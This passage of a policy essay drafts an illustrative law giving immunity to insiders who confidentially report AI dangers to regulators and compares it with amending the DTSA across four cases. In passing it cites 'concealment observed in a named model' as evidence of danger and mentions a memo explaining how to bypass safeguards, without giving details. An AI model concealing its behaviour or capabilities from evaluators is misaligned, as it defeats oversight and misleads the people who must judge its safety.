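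> **Illustration: immunity for confidential reports about AI**
>
> **(a) Immunity.** An insider has no civil, criminal or administrative liability, under any law or contract, for making a protected report or for copying material to make one. No person may cancel or withhold an insider's property, including equity, because of a protected report.
>
> **(b) Protected report.** An insider makes a protected report by giving information in confidence to a recipient in subsection (c), if the insider reasonably believes that:
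>
> (1) the information shows a violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, arising from the development, storage, use or release of an AI system; and
>
> (2) the recipient needs the information to understand, check or act on the report.
>
> Greater severity may make up for lower probability or longer delay.
>
> **(c) Recipients.** The recipients are the designated office, any other federal or state agency, and a lawyer whom the insider consults about the report.
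>
> **(d) Limits.** This section does not protect:
>
> (1) a statement that the insider knows is false;
>
> (2) entry into an account, computer or place without permission;
>
> (3) copying or disclosing model weights;
>
> (4) disclosing a working method for defeating safeguards to anyone except the designated office;
>
> (5) disclosing classified information to anyone without authority to receive it;
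>
> (6) disclosing a privileged communication, as distinct from the facts it describes; or
>
> (7) the insider's own part in the conduct reported.
>
> An insider who exceeds a limit loses immunity only for that act or material.
>
> **(e) Early dismissal.** At the start of a case, an insider may file the report under seal with a sworn statement of when, why and to whom they made it. The court shall pause discovery, except on a specific disputed fact, and shall rule within 60 days. It shall dismiss any claim or charge over the report unless the other side offers specific evidence that the insider has no immunity. If the case continues, the other side must disprove immunity by clear and convincing evidence, or beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal case. A party that loses a civil claim because of this section shall pay the insider's legal costs.

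The immunity clause doesn't stop a company from firing a whistleblower, so Congress would need to pair it with a ban on retaliation such as the AWPA's.

### The reasons for this wording

The danger test borrows the words "substantial and specific" so that judges can use decades of decisions about federal employees. The sentence on severity covers cases like the researcher's, where there is a 1% chance of a disaster in five years. The researcher would still need concrete evidence, such as the concealment observed in a named model. Wilson and colleagues would also protect reports that a company has broken its public commitments. The clause leaves out such reports because some broken promises endanger nobody, and reports of those that hide a danger would usually qualify anyway.

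The clause requires reasonable belief instead of good faith alone. Immunity takes away the company's right to sue over its secrets, so it seems fair to require some basis for the report. The same standard applies to the choice of evidence, because a tester can't know exactly which scores a regulator will need.

Any federal or state agency can receive a report, so the tester doesn't lose immunity by choosing the wrong one. The clause leaves out members of Congress because they don't have an agency's duty to keep trade secrets. Many supporters of whistleblower laws would object, and the AWPA includes Congress. An insider could still warn a senator without revealing a secret, and a committee could then demand the evidence from the company.

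Subsection (a) bars all claims over the report because a company can sue over a single disclosure for trade-secret theft, breach of contract and conversion of property. It also covers copying, because insiders can face charges over how they prepared a disclosure, as the Australian tax official Richard Boyle did. A company could still sue an insider for lying, breaking in or giving a copy to a rival.

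The procedure in subsection (e) resembles California's law against lawsuits meant to silence people. That law lets a defendant ask a judge to strike a claim over statements to the government. The request normally pauses discovery, and if the claimant loses, they must pay the defendant's legal fees. The Ninth Circuit held in 2010 that the law doesn't apply to federal claims, so a company can avoid it by suing under federal trade-secret law.

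Companies could fairly object to the burden of proof, because a confidential report leaves them with little evidence of what the insider disclosed. The insider must therefore give the court the report and a sworn account, and the judge can allow questions about a specific fact. For example, if security logs show that the insider also sent the files to a personal account, the company can ask what happened to them.

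### Adding dangers to the DTSA immunity instead

Wilson and colleagues propose a simpler change, which would extend the DTSA immunity to information about significant risks to public welfare but still prohibit public disclosure. Congress could do this by adding a few words after "suspected violation of law".

One advantage of amending the DTSA immunity is that lawyers already know it and employers already have to mention it in their contracts. The change would also help employees in every industry, and a short amendment would be easier to pass than a new clause with seven limits.

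But the company could still pursue the NDA claim while the tester spent months proving immunity. The amended DTSA would also be too broad, because it wouldn't limit how much an insider can disclose. An employee could confidentially give an official a complete set of model weights and be immune, as long as the only purpose was to report a danger.

### The two approaches in four cases

| Case | Illustrative clause | DTSA immunity with dangers added |
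|---|---|---|
| The tester's memo to a regulator | Immune from all claims over the report, with a ruling within 60 days | Immune from trade-secret claims only, and may have to prove it after a long case |
| The same memo sent to a newspaper | No immunity | No immunity |
| Model weights copied and given to an official | No immunity for the weights, but immunity for a separate written warning | Probably immune from trade-secret claims over the disclosure, but other claims remain |
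| A mistaken but reasonable report to a regulator | Immune from all claims over the report | Probably immune from trade-secret claims, if "suspected" also applies to dangers |

The tester's original memo is the easiest case for the clause. The company might argue that a summary would have been enough, but it would need specific evidence that the tester couldn't reasonably have thought the scores were necessary. If the memo explained how to bypass the safeguards and went to an agency other than the designated office, the tester would lose immunity for the explanation but keep it for the scores.

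If the tester sends the memo to a newspaper, neither approach gives immunity, even if a regulator has already ignored the same warning. The tester might still defeat the company's lawsuit with the older public-safety privilege, and a prosecutor would have to prove that the tester intended to benefit someone economically. The lack of immunity here is the clause's harshest result, and Congress could soften it by requiring the designated office to answer within a fixed time.

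The two approaches differ most over copied weights. Suppose an engineer who believes a model is dangerous copies its weights to an encrypted drive and gives the drive to an agency. The amended DTSA would probably protect the disclosure, although the company could still sue over the copying. The clause would protect only the engineer's written warning. Neither approach would protect giving a second copy to a rival.

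In the last case, the company has mislabelled a chart, so the tester reports another model's alarming scores as the new model's. The regulator finds the mistake a week later. The clause protects the tester because a reasonable person with the same chart would have believed it. If the company shows the tester the error and the tester still sends the scores to a second agency, the clause does not protect the tester for that second report.
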